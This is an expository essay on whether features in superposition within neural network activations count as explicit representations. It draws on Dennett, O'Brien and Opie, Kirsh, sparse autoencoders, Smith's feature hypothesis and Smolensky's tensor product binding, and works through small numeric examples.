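# Do Features in Superposition Count as Explicit Representations?

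## Explicit tokens, directions and superposition

An explicit representation is a piece of information that has a physical object of its own inside the system that uses it. The standard example is a word on a page. Philosophers and cognitive scientists contrast this with less direct ways of carrying information, such as in a skill or as a consequence of something else the system has stored. The contrast mattered a good deal in the 1980s and 1990s, when they argued over whether the mind works like a digital computer or a neural network. Nothing in a neural network looks much like a word on a page. The network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a level of activity, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

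Researchers have a rough picture of how today's language models, which are neural networks, encode information. At any one place and moment in the network, the activity of the units forms a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each property the network represents, called a feature, corresponds to a pattern in that list, and when several features are present, their patterns add up.

So take a model that is partway through a French sentence about a dog, and suppose that its activation vector is a "dog" pattern plus a "French" pattern. Does the network contain two tokens at that moment, or one? ("Token" here means a particular physical occurrence of a representation, in the way that a page with "dog" printed twice has two tokens of one word. Language-model engineers use the same term for a chunk of text, which is a different thing.)

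Two works on related questions start from the same definition of "explicit" but imply different answers. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, thinks it clear that features encoded this way, each standing for some property of the input, would be explicit representations, so two features in one activation pattern would count as two tokens. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, hold that an activation pattern never has more than one content, so the same pattern would count as one token.

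### Dennett's four kinds of representation

The definition comes from Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, written in the early 1980s. A system represents some information explicitly if and only if the functionally relevant place in the system contains a physically structured object, made of elements that have an interpretation, and the system has some mechanism for reading it. A sentence in ink clearly meets this definition because the marks have a structure, English gives them an interpretation, and a literate person can read them. O'Brien and Opie give the example of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. The symbols on the tape are the explicit representations, and the head is the mechanism that reads them.

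Dennett's other three kinds are easiest to see on the same machine. Suppose its tape encodes "every dog in this house is French" and "Rex is a dog in this house".

- "Rex is French" is *implicit*, because it follows logically from what the tape explicitly says. Nothing more is needed. The machine may have no way of drawing the conclusion, which is why O'Brien and Opie regard the notion as purely logical and of no use in explaining what a system does.
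- If the machine can draw the conclusion and write it down, then "Rex is French" is *potentially explicit* until it does so.
- What the head does on meeting a given symbol is *tacit*. The machine's construction embodies that information, and no symbol anywhere need stand for it.

One could also write some of the head's rules on the tape, which is how stored-program computers work. But something has to carry out the written rules, and if it needed written rules of its own, the regress would never stop. Dennett credits Gilbert Ryle with this argument, which concludes that some system at the bottom must simply have the know-how. Smith applies the argument to chess. A network could look up an explicit rule for how knights move, or it could have an assortment of circuits and heuristics that together produce legal knight moves, without any item that stands for the rule.

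Good behaviour is weak evidence that a representation is explicit. A model could handle French sentences about dogs perfectly well while representing "French" only tacitly. To show that a representation is explicit, researchers have to find the representing object and the mechanism that reads it.

The definition has a structural part (there is an object) and a process part (something can read it), and theorists disagree about which matters more. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) describes the two camps and argues for a position in between that keeps a structural requirement but lets explicitness come in degrees. Dennett's wording also leaves open whether two items of information may share one object, which matters more for the dog and the French. The question doesn't arise for a tape, because each symbol has its own square. O'Brien and Opie read "explicit" as requiring a physically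 discrete object for each item. This demand for physical distinctness is the part of the idea that is hard to apply to neural networks.

### Directions in a plane

Interpretability researchers picture activations geometrically. The activations of two units can be drawn on a plane, with the activity of unit 1 on the horizontal axis and the activity of unit 2 on the vertical axis. Any activation vector is an arrow from the origin to a point on that plane.

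A feature's direction is an arrow of length 1. Let the "dog" direction be $\mathbf{u} = (0.8, 0.6)$, which points up and to the right, and let the "French" direction be $\mathbf{v} = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which points up and to the left. If "dog" is active with strength 3 and "French" with strength 2, the activation vector is

$$\mathbf{x} = 3\mathbf{u} + 2\mathbf{v} = (1.2,\ 3.4).$$

Neither unit belongs to either feature. Unit 1 has an activity of 1.2 because "dog" contributes 2.4 to it and "French" contributes −1.2.

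A dot product recovers each feature's strength by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For "dog" this gives $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{u} = 1.2 \times 0.8 + 3.4 \times 0.6 = 3$, and for "French", $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{v} = 2$. The readings are exact because the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), so $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} = 0$ and neither feature affects the other's reading. Networks also compute dot products all the time. A unit in the next layer multiplies each incoming activity by a connection weight and sums the results, so a unit with incoming weights 0.8 and 0.6 receives exactly the "dog" reading. Networks can therefore read directions, even if there are other objections to calling directions explicit.

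The same arrow now has two descriptions. Its coordinates are (1.2, 3.4) along the units' axes and (3, 2) along the "dog" and "French" axes. Each set of axes is a basis, and changing the basis changes the numbers without moving the arrow. Someone who looks for tokens among the units finds two numbers that each mix both features, but in the other basis "dog" and "French" each have their own number, like separate words.

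Whether the axes defined by a network's units are special depends on the part of the network, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). In some parts, such as the layer that turns words into vectors, one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model with different axes that behaves identically. The units' axes are not special there. In other parts, the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the units' axes what the paper calls a privileged basis. But features need not line up even with a privileged basis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so it would be hard to say what that unit is a token of if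 each token had to be a unit.

So far the sheet has two features and two dimensions. Now add a third feature, "plural", with direction $\mathbf{p} = (1, 0)$. A plane has no room for a third direction at right angles to both of the others, and $\mathbf{p}$ overlaps with each of them. The vector $\mathbf{x}$ contains no "plural" at all, yet its dot product with $\mathbf{p}$ is 1.2. That false reading is interference. Encoding more features than there are dimensions, at the cost of some interference, is what Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They propose that networks get away with it because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time, and because directions in a space of many dimensions can be almost orthogonal. (How small the interference can get is a matter for mathematics; in a plane it is bad.)

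### Two things called superposition

Philosophers used the word "superposition" long before Elhage and colleagues did, often in a different sense, to mean storing many items in one set of connection weights. Much of the confusion about whether superposed features are explicit comes from conflating the two senses.

Here is the second kind in the same plane. Suppose the network should respond to "dog" with the output $\mathbf{r} = (1, 1)$ and to "French" with the output $\mathbf{s} = (2, 1)$. Four weights are enough to store both associations:

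$$M = \mathbf{r}\mathbf{u}^{T} + \mathbf{s}\mathbf{v}^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 2.2 \\ 0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $\mathbf{u}$ gives $\mathbf{r}$, and multiplying it by $\mathbf{v}$ gives $\mathbf{s}$. Each of the four weights is the sum of a term from the "dog" association and a term from the "French" one. The −0.4 in the corner, for instance, is 0.8 minus 1.2.

This has the same mathematical form as the activation vector, a sum whose parts share all their numbers. But the activation vector exists only while the model is processing that sentence, and it holds only the few features that are active. The weights stay fixed whatever the input, and they hold everything the network has learned. Sparsity therefore helps with the activation vector in a way that it does not obviously help with the weights, where every term is always present.

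O'Brien and Opie also treat weights and activations differently. They call storage in weights superpositional and conclude that its contents are only potentially explicit, because no physically discrete part of the network corresponds to any one of them. But they count stable activation patterns as explicit, so their argument does not show that features in superposition in a language model's activations fail to be explicit. Likewise, finding a clean "dog" direction in the activations does not show whether the model's knowledge that dogs bark has its own token in the weights.

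The philosophers' worry can also apply to active representations, not only to weights. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, denies that two contents are explicit when they have exactly the same physical parts as their vehicle. He thinks this happens mostly in stored knowledge, but he allows that two contents could share a vehicle completely while both are active. In the plane, "dog" and "French" both use units 1 and 2, which are the only units.

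"Superposition" also has a smaller ambiguity when applied to activations. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use a definition from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky: a representation is superpositional when the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and B. They test this on an image network. The vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball comes close to the vector for a picture of both, as it does with photographs of a real dog and a real cat. Over ten such examples, the match was well above a baseline for the network's vectors but not for the raw pixels. This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that the network represents combinations by adding vectors. It isn't evidence that the network has more features than dimensions, because the vectors for "dog" and "French" would add just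 as well in a two-dimensional space with no other features. From here on, "superposition" means having more features than dimensions in one activation space, and "superpositional storage" means the sharing of weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The feature directions were given in the plane, but in a real model researchers have to infer them from many activation vectors. Sparse dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the model's activations without changing the model. The version below comes from Bricken and colleagues, who worked with a layer of 512 units in a one-layer language model.

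The autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, usually many more than the layer has units. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a value for each latent $i$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i.$$

Apart from the constants $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$, this is a dot product between the activation vector and one row of the matrix $W_e$. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive value. The constants can help remove false readings. If the encoder subtracted 1.5 from the "plural" latent before applying ReLU, the false reading of 1.2 would become zero, but so would a weak, correct reading.

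The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is an arrow of length 1, the direction that belongs to latent $i$. Training adjusts all of these numbers together so as to make the following quantity small, averaged over the data:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

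The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by $\lambda$. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $a_i$ and stretching every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most closely studied one with 4,096 latents.

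The penalty is needed because different combinations of features can reconstruct the same vector exactly. With "dog", "French" and "plural" all available, the vector (1.2, 3.4) is 3 of "dog" plus 2 of "French". It is also 2.2 of "dog" plus 2.6 of "French" plus 1 of "plural", or 4.25 of "French" plus 3.75 of "plural". The total activities of these combinations are 5, 5.8 and 8, so the penalty favours the first, which is the correct one.

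But suppose the autoencoder has one more latent, "French dog", whose direction runs along (1.2, 3.4). This latent can rebuild the vector by itself with an activity of about 3.6, which is lower than the earlier total of 5. If French dogs are common in the data and the two features usually occur in that proportion, training favours learning the combination when the autoencoder has latents to spare. Smith makes the same point with coloured shapes. A model that represents three colours and three shapes has six features, but a large enough autoencoder may learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. In the limit, it could keep one latent for every data point. So an autoencoder that is supposed to reveal whether the network has two tokens or one can return either answer, depending partly on how many latents the researcher gave it.

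For this reason a latent is a candidate for a feature of the model, and the dictionary is a hypothesis about which features the model has. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They take no position, though they think that finding similar features in different models is some evidence for the first view. They also point out that the dictionary's training objective ignores what the rest of the language model does with a direction. A direction that nothing downstream uses would lower the loss just as well as one that the model depends on. This is a weakness if one wants Dennett's reading mechanism, but it also means that downstream effects can serve as an independent check on the dictionary.

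Bricken and colleagues chose their method over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms, which they worried might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Such features would not be explicit by Dennett's definition, even if the patterns were real, because the model could not read them. The encoder described above is built much like a layer of the language model, so a layer could plausibly extract whatever the encoder can, though this does not show that any layer of this model does.

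Researchers have since become less optimistic about the dictionaries. They at first hoped that each direction would represent a single concept, with the amount along it roughly indicating intensity or confidence, as Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* recalls. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) finds mixed results, with autoencoders better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Smith, looking back on his own essay, regards autoencoders as useful for exploration and as approximations, but no longer as a search for the model's true variables. A list of latents with sensible-looking labels is therefore not enough to show that a model has explicit features, though none of this shows that models lack them.

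### Three demands

Steiner reports the cognitive scientist David Kirsh's list of what makes written words such a good model of explicitness. Each word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when moved, and has a determinate meaning that a reader of the language can access directly. Applied to a sum of directions, these properties amount to roughly three conditions that would be enough for a feature to count as explicit.

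Separability requires that the network can read each feature off the sum without mistaking it for the others. In the plane, "dog" and "French" pass because their dot products are exactly 3 and 2. "Plural" fails because its dot product is 1.2 even though the feature is absent, unless a bias can remove this error without also removing real cases. The reader must be the network, because an outside analyst with unlimited computing time may be able to separate features that the network cannot.

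A page also has a definite number of words on it. If a network's features are explicit in the same way, they should form a determinate set of tokens. There should be a fact about which directions carry the features, and it should not depend on the size of an autoencoder's dictionary or the random seed used to train it. If one autoencoder finds "dog" and "French", another finds "French dog", and nothing about the network favours either result, it is hard to see what would settle whether there are two tokens or one.

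Individual manipulability requires that one can change one item without changing the rest, as one can strike out "French" and leave "dog" in place. Subtracting $3\mathbf{u}$ from the activation vector removes "dog" and leaves the "French" reading at exactly 2. This alone is too weak a test, because one can change one coordinate and hold the other fixed for any two directions that are not parallel, including pairs the network does not use. The requirement is substantive only if it concerns what the network does next. Removing "dog" should remove its effects wherever later layers use it, and the model should still write in French.

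## Arguments about what makes two representations physically distinct

A feature could meet all three of these demands while sharing all its units with other features, as "dog" and "French" do in the plane. O'Brien and Opie's requirement of physical distinctness is stricter, since each item must have an object that belongs to it alone. It is unclear how to apply this requirement to a sum, and philosophers who have tried to define physical distinctness have proposed quite different criteria.

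### One pattern, one content

The requirement of physical discreteness comes from O'Brien and Opie's theory of consciousness. They propose that conscious experience is identical to the brain's explicit representation of information. They call this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by what the representing objects (the vehicles) are, whereas a process theory would explain it by what the rest of the brain does with those objects. To keep it a vehicle theory, they have to distinguish explicit information from other information without referring to how the brain uses it. Physical discreteness seems to make this possible, because it looks like something one could check by examining the vehicle alone.

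They find suitable objects in networks that settle, where the units' activities change for a while under a steady input and then stay constant. The resulting pattern is a definite physical object. It affects other networks in a way that depends on its exact profile, and in their view it has exactly one content. Before the network settles, there is no definite pattern to interpret. The weights, which all the patterns share, still don't qualify.

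The brain can still have many explicit representations at once on O'Brien and Opie's view, since they think it consists of hundreds or perhaps thousands of specialised networks, each with its own pattern. Part of their evidence is a patient who lost the ability to see motion after damage to one region of her brain. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, but the rest of her vision seemed normal. Because damage can remove one element of experience and leave the others, they infer that the elements have separate vehicles in separate places. This inference is sensible, but it treats the removal of one item at a time as evidence of separate vehicles, and one can also remove "dog" from a sum inside a single network without changing the "French" reading.

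Hugh Clapin's *What, exactly, is explicitness?* (1999), a commentary published with the article, describes a network whose patterns seem to have two contents. Its input units are split into two groups so that it can receive two inputs at once, and its middle layer represents both in one activation vector. If the middle layer has two units, for example, an input unit for "dog" could connect to them with weights 0.8 and 0.6, and one for "French" with weights −0.6 and 0.8. Inputs of 3 and 2 would then produce the vector (1.2, 3.4). A third layer could recover both inputs exactly from this vector, so it is hard to see why the pattern should have only one content.

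O'Brien and Opie answer that Clapin has merely described two patterns combining into a third. They think the content of a pattern depends on where it lies among all the patterns the trained network can produce, and no pattern can lie at two points at once. Their example is NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that turns English spelling into speech sounds. The arrangement of patterns across the 80 units in its middle layer mirrors the arrangement of letter-to-sound correspondences in English, and they think a pattern gets its content from this structural match.

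The pattern (1.2, 3.4) is only one point, but a ship's position is also only one point, and it has both a latitude and a longitude. Adding "French" moves the pattern by $2\mathbf{v}$ whether or not the sentence is about a dog. If patterns get their content from their arrangement, this regular shift seems to be part of what the arrangement represents. So the theory of content that O'Brien and Opie favour seems to support Clapin's reading at least as well as their own.

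They could reply that the pattern has one complex content, such as "a French sentence about a dog". That may be right, but it doesn't settle how many tokens there are, since "Rex barks" also has one complex content and contains two words. They would need to add that the parts of the pattern have no content of their own. This is plausible if the parts are units, since an activity of 1.2 in unit 1 means nothing by itself, but the dispute is about directions.

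A better reply is that nothing in the arrow itself separates 3 of "dog" from 2 of "French", and other combinations of directions add up to the same arrow. Someone who examines only the vehicle finds a single arrow, which divides into those two parts only when there is a reader. The weakness of this reply is that Dennett's definition includes a reader. Whether the parts of a sum are really there without one is a separate, long-running dispute.

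O'Brien and Opie could also exclude language models altogether. They hold that a digital simulation of a network contains no activation pattern, only symbols that describe one, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. Language models run on digital chips, so by this standard the explicit tokens in the machine would be the stored numbers 1.2 and 3.4, and they would represent the activity of units, not dogs. But the answer would then depend on the hardware, not on how the features share a vector. Dennett and Westbury (1999), in *Stability is not intrinsic*, also object to the premise. They can't see why the stability of a simulated network should be any less powerful than that of a physical one.

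### What counts as a discrete object?

Jennifer Church (1999), in *Does explicitness help?*, argues that it isn't clear what counts as a physically discrete object in a brain. The neurons that encode an item might have to encode nothing else, or they might have to be next to each other, or it might be enough that they fire in a unique pattern.

If a physically distinct representation needs neurons that encode nothing else, then NETtalk has no explicit representations, because it uses the same 80 units for every pattern. If a unique pattern is enough, activation patterns qualify, but the weights become harder to exclude, because a particular setting of the weights is also a unique arrangement of physical parts. Church points out that unconscious information is also encoded in particular states of particular neurons. She suspects that the theory really depends on stability, not explicitness.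 Stability may matter only because a stable event can have a stable causal role, which would bring back the process theory that the proposal was meant to avoid.

In their response, O'Brien and Opie accuse her of confusing potentially explicit information with potentially active information. They think that the information in a network's weights is active every time the network responds to an input. They also add the condition that the physical resources encoding one item must differ from those encoding any other, so that explicit representations are "semantically discrete" as well as physically discrete.

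This condition deals with the weights but leaves Church's first question open, because "resources" can mean either the units or the whole pattern. If the resources are the units, every pattern in a network shares its resources with every other, and none is explicit. If the resource is the whole pattern, two patterns that occur at different moments have different resources. But "dog" and "French" occur at the same moment in one pattern, and they count as one item under this condition only if we have already decided that directions can't be resources.

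Clapin objects that Dennett's definition does not require each object to have a single semantic value. The definition also allows maps and diagrams as well as sentences. Clapin thinks even a set of weights could satisfy it, because the weights form a structured object in the right place, they are one of many possible settings that could carry information, and the network reads them whenever an input arrives. O'Brien and Opie concede that Dennett does not state their condition. They note that all of his examples satisfy it, and say they are free to depart from him where their own distinction is more useful.

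Clapin's other example is a recording of an orchestra. Every stretch of the groove on a vinyl record carries the sound of all the instruments playing at that moment, and no part of it carries the violins alone. He argues that if the record represents the music explicitly, then sharing a vehicle doesn't make a representation non-explicit. This is a good argument against the view that explicit representations can never share a vehicle, but it doesn't settle whether the violin part is explicit. The record player reproduces the total sound and has no mechanism for reading the violin part alone. A trained listener can pick out the violins, so the answer depends on whether the system includes the listener.

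For Clapin, the remaining difference between activations and weights is how widely a system can use them, which is a difference in process. Other parts of the system can use an activation pattern for many purposes, whereas information in the weights is hard to move or use elsewhere. Dennett and Westbury reach a similar conclusion about stability. One network might get a steady signal by sampling another at certain places and times, even though the overall activity keeps changing. Whether the signal is stable then depends on both networks.

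### Kirsh on separable states

If the reader matters this much, one might as well define explicitness by what a reader can do. David Kirsh argued for roughly this before the exchange, in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). He thinks ordinary intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent. Some concern structure (what physically exists in the system), and others concern process (how easily the system can get at the information).

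A representation can be explicit by a structural standard and still make some information slow to retrieve. In a printed telephone directory, every number has its own place on a page, so the directory is fully explicit by that standard. Looking up a person's number by name takes a moment, but finding out whose number ends in 4471 could take all day, even though the answer is printed there.

Kirsh's conditions still require some structure, but the process of accessing information matters more. The states that encode information must be easily separable from one another. A reader must be able to tell without much effort which symbol it has and what the symbol means. It must also be able to read the symbol in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the material.

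Two representations can be easily separable even if they are in the same place. Suppose someone prints two words on top of each other in black. They are hard to read, and in a bad case nobody could say which strokes belong to which word. If one word is red and the other blue, they still occupy the same patch of paper, but a reader with a red filter and a blue filter can read each of them right away, because the filters let the reader respond to one word and ignore the other. Similarly, taking a dot product with one of two orthogonal directions picks out what lies along that direction and ignores what lies along the other.

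The constant-time condition suggests what "easily" could mean here. Reading "dog" from (1.2, 3.4) takes two multiplications and one addition, and would take the same number if the vector contained ten other features. Interference might make the answer wrong, but it wouldn't make the reading slower. A method that tried combinations of features until it found the sparsest one would take longer as candidates were added, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Features that only such a method could recover would not be easily separable in Kirsh's sense.

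Robert Hadley replied that the constant-time condition is much too strict because it would exclude virtually all sentences of natural language from explicit representation, a serious problem for an account that starts from written words. He also denied that Kirsh had shown the ordinary intuitions to be inconsistent, and he offered definitions that keep most of them. But his objection is to the time limit and does not affect the requirement of separability. A long sentence takes longer to understand than a short one, but its words are no harder to tell apart. For features, it seems enough to require that the network can separate them in the few steps of computation it has available.

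### Henry's keys

The demand that one can change an item by itself comes from a different source, an argument about whether beliefs exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if certain neural network models of memory are correct, beliefs do not exist. They don't claim that the models are correct. Their argument relies on an account of what beliefs are in everyday psychology, which they call propositional modularity. On this account, beliefs are functionally discrete, have semantic content, and cause other beliefs and behaviour.

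Their example of functional discreteness is a man called Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. People find this story intelligible, which suggests that they think a person can lose beliefs one at a time. A belief still depends on other knowledge, since nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators. But given that background, the one belief can come or go while the rest remain.

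Older models of memory have this property by design. In a semantic network, a diagram psychologists used to model memory, each stored proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting a node removes that proposition from the model and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues contrast such models with networks that store many propositions in one set of weights.

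Functional discreteness is weaker than physical discreteness. A computer can scatter a file across a disk, among pieces of other files, and still delete it without affecting them. Steiner would call this distributed rather than superpositional storage, because the vehicle is spread out but each part belongs to only one item at a time. He also notes that the discreteness classical theories of mind require could, logically, be only functional, although their defenders usually assume it is physical as well. So Henry's case alone shows that something must be able to remove a belief without removing others, but not that the belief needs parts of its own.

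Ramsey and colleagues give two further examples, about which desire or belief causes an action or conclusion. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. According to everyday psychology, there is a fact about which desire took her there today, and the other may have played no role. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau may have two independent grounds for concluding that the butler is lying (the hotel was closed, and the train wasn't running) but draw the conclusion from only one of them.

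This makes removal a trickier test than Henry's case suggests. Suppose Alice went to the office because she wanted to see her assistant, and we could delete that desire and run the morning again. She might still go, this time for the e-mail, even though the deleted desire caused her to go the first time. Similarly, if a researcher removes a feature and the model's output stays the same, the feature may have contributed nothing to that output, or something else may have made the same contribution once the feature was gone.

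Henry's belief is also stored, and he has it even while he is asleep. Removing "dog" from an activation vector is more like distracting Henry from the thought of his keys than making him forget where they are.

### Four readings of "physically distinct"

These authors' arguments rely on at least four different readings of "physically distinct". None of the authors lists these readings together, so the classification below is new.

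- **Different places.** Two items are distinct if they occupy different parts of the system, such as different squares of a tape or different networks in a brain.
- **Different total states.** Two items are distinct if the system as a whole is in a different state when it represents one than when it represents the other.
- **Independently readable components.** Two items are distinct if the system can read each of them whatever the value of the other.
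- **Independently alterable components.** Two items are distinct if one can change either of them, together with its effects, and leave the other and its effects as they were.

A telephone keypad is a useful test case because it sends meaningful chords. Each key plays two tones at once, one for its row and one for its column. The 5 key plays 770 hertz and 1,336 hertz. Both tones travel down the same wire as one varying voltage, so they aren't in different places, and the wire is in only one total state at any moment. But filters at the other end pick out each tone separately. If the lower tone changes to 852 hertz and the other stays the same, the equipment registers an 8, which is one row down in the same column.

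Some chords work less well because their notes share frequencies. Musical notes have overtones, which are fainter tones at multiples of the main frequency. If one instrument plays a note at 220 hertz and another plays one at 440, the first overtone of the lower note is also at 440 hertz, so a filter that removes the higher note also removes part of the lower one. Directions that are not orthogonal interfere in much the same way.

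| | Different places | Different total states | Independently readable | Independently alterable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words in a written sentence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two notes in a chord | No | No | Yes, if their frequencies don't overlap | Yes, if their frequencies don't overlap |
| Two features in a summed vector | No | No | Exactly if orthogonal; otherwise with interference | The vector can be changed; the effects depend on later layers |

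A page that contains two words is in one total state, just as the wire is. This explains the second column, which may look odd because the two words in a sentence are obviously distinct. Comparing total states can show that a page with "dog" on it differs from a page with "French" on it, and that the vector for "dog" alone, (2.4, 1.8), differs from the vector for "French" alone, (−1.2, 1.6). But one can't tell from this comparison how many items are present together in a vector or on a page. To identify two words on one page, one first has to divide the page into places and then look at the state of each.

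O'Brien and Opie do roughly this with the brain. They use place to count representations in different networks and total state to distinguish patterns within one network. This gives sensible answers for a brain made of many small networks. But it counts a single activation vector that carries many features as one token, regardless of what the network does with the vector.

Kirsh's separability is close to the third reading, and propositional modularity is the source of the fourth. Experiments can test both, and features may be distinct on one reading but not the other. A network might read "dog" and "French" accurately in one layer and then use them together to choose the word "chien". Removing "French" would then change the effect of "dog". That shouldn't count against their being distinct, since replacing one word in a sentence can also change what the whole sentence leads a reader to do.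 A fair test has to separate the effects a feature has by itself from those it has only in combination with others.

The right reading depends partly on why one wants explicit representations. Someone who wants to identify consciousness with a physical object has a reason to insist on places or total states. But those two readings seem too strict if the aim is to explain how a network uses information or to change one thing it represents. They would count the keypad's signal as one item, although the equipment detects two items in it and either can be changed alone.

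### Smith and the linear representation hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith reaches his verdict on features without considering these arguments. His model cases of explicit representation are a spreadsheet cell, a logical formula and a function definition in a program, and he moves straight from these to directions in superposition. This step is less obvious than he makes it sound, because a spreadsheet cell has its own place and a direction doesn't. It is justified if a readable component is enough for explicit representation, as it may well be on Dennett's definition, but not if explicitness requires the stricter condition that O'Brien and Opie added.

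His main concern is how much of a network's information takes this form. The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes as the claim that a layer represents a set of features by a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Evidence often comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces this work to Alain and Bengio, who found in 2016 that such classifiers could extract features like the presence of a cat or a dog increasingly well from the deeper layers of image networks. Researchers have since found probes that read sentiment and the state of a game.

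A successful probe shows that an outside reader can recover the property, but not that the network does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear representation, in which a vector is built as a sum of features, from linear accessibility, which also requires that a linear operation can recover those features, and proves that accessibility is the stronger requirement. Only accessibility bears directly on the third reading, because a sum could contain a feature's direction in the right amount and still be too crowded for a dot product to recover it.

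Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, from a strong version, that they represent all their features this way. He thinks the weak version has considerable evidence behind it and the strong one is much more speculative. Finding more directions strengthens the case for the weak version but adds little support for the strong one, because networks may still represent other features differently.

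People often combine the strong version with the assumption that each direction stands for one thing a human could recognise, but the two are independent. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which records how many times a program has repeated some step. A network could give such a counter its own direction, which would play a definite role but correspond to nothing in the input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the direction would struggle to say what it means, even though it might be an explicit representation.

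The alternative is tacit representation, which Smith illustrates with AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose AlphaZero chooses one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first move led to better positions on average. Some facts about the strength of a position may be readable from the network, but perhaps no part of AlphaZero represents the reason for this choice, short of the whole system carrying out the search. The program is disposed to choose the better move, and in that sense it tacitly represents which one is better.

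He makes a related point about a direction that responds to Arabic text. A researcher can learn from the direction the form in which the network holds the result, but not how the network arrived at it. Such a direction might respond to the letters of the Arabic alphabet alone or to grammar as well. The computation that produces the direction could itself be tacit, with the direction as a by-product. Researchers could therefore identify an explicit token for "Arabic" even if most of the network's knowledge of Arabic has no token.

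This limits what we can conclude from a failed search for a direction. If a model reliably answers questions about some subject but no one can find a feature for it, the feature may be hidden in superposition, or the model may represent the information tacitly. Even a perfect method for finding directions would miss information that is represented tacitly.

In a later review of his essay, Smith says he should have been more confident and called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the regress argument probably always defeated any version in which a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, since we can then ask how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are a network's main internal format and leave open what they mean, though he remains sceptical of that too.

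## Arguments about whether the components of a sum are present in it

A network that processes English has to represent more than a list of features. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "chase" each have a direction, and the network represents a sentence by adding the directions of its words. Addition gives the same result in any order, so "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" get the same vector, and it is impossible to recover who chased whom from that vector.

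*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives a general solution that still uses addition. Smolensky began the work as a response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not properly represent structured things like sentences. The dispute that followed was largely about whether the components of a sum are still present in it.

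### Fillers and roles

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "the dog chases the cat", "dog" fills the role of agent (the one who acts) and "cat" fills the role of patient (the one acted on). Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The resulting grid is the tensor product (written ⊗) of the two vectors, and each number in it is the activity of one "binding unit". The network then adds the grids.

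For the smallest possible example, let "dog" and "agent" both be (1, 0), and let "cat" and "patient" both be (0, 1). (These are not the directions used in the plane earlier.) With a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role,

$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{cat}\otimes\text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

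If the cat chases the dog, the ones appear in the other two corners, so the two sentences no longer collide. (The verb could have a role of its own, but that would take a third dimension.)

Multiplying the matrix by the "agent" vector recovers the filler for that role, (1, 0), which is "dog". Multiplying it by the "patient" vector recovers "cat". Smolensky calls this unbinding and proves that it can be done exactly whenever the vectors for the roles in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

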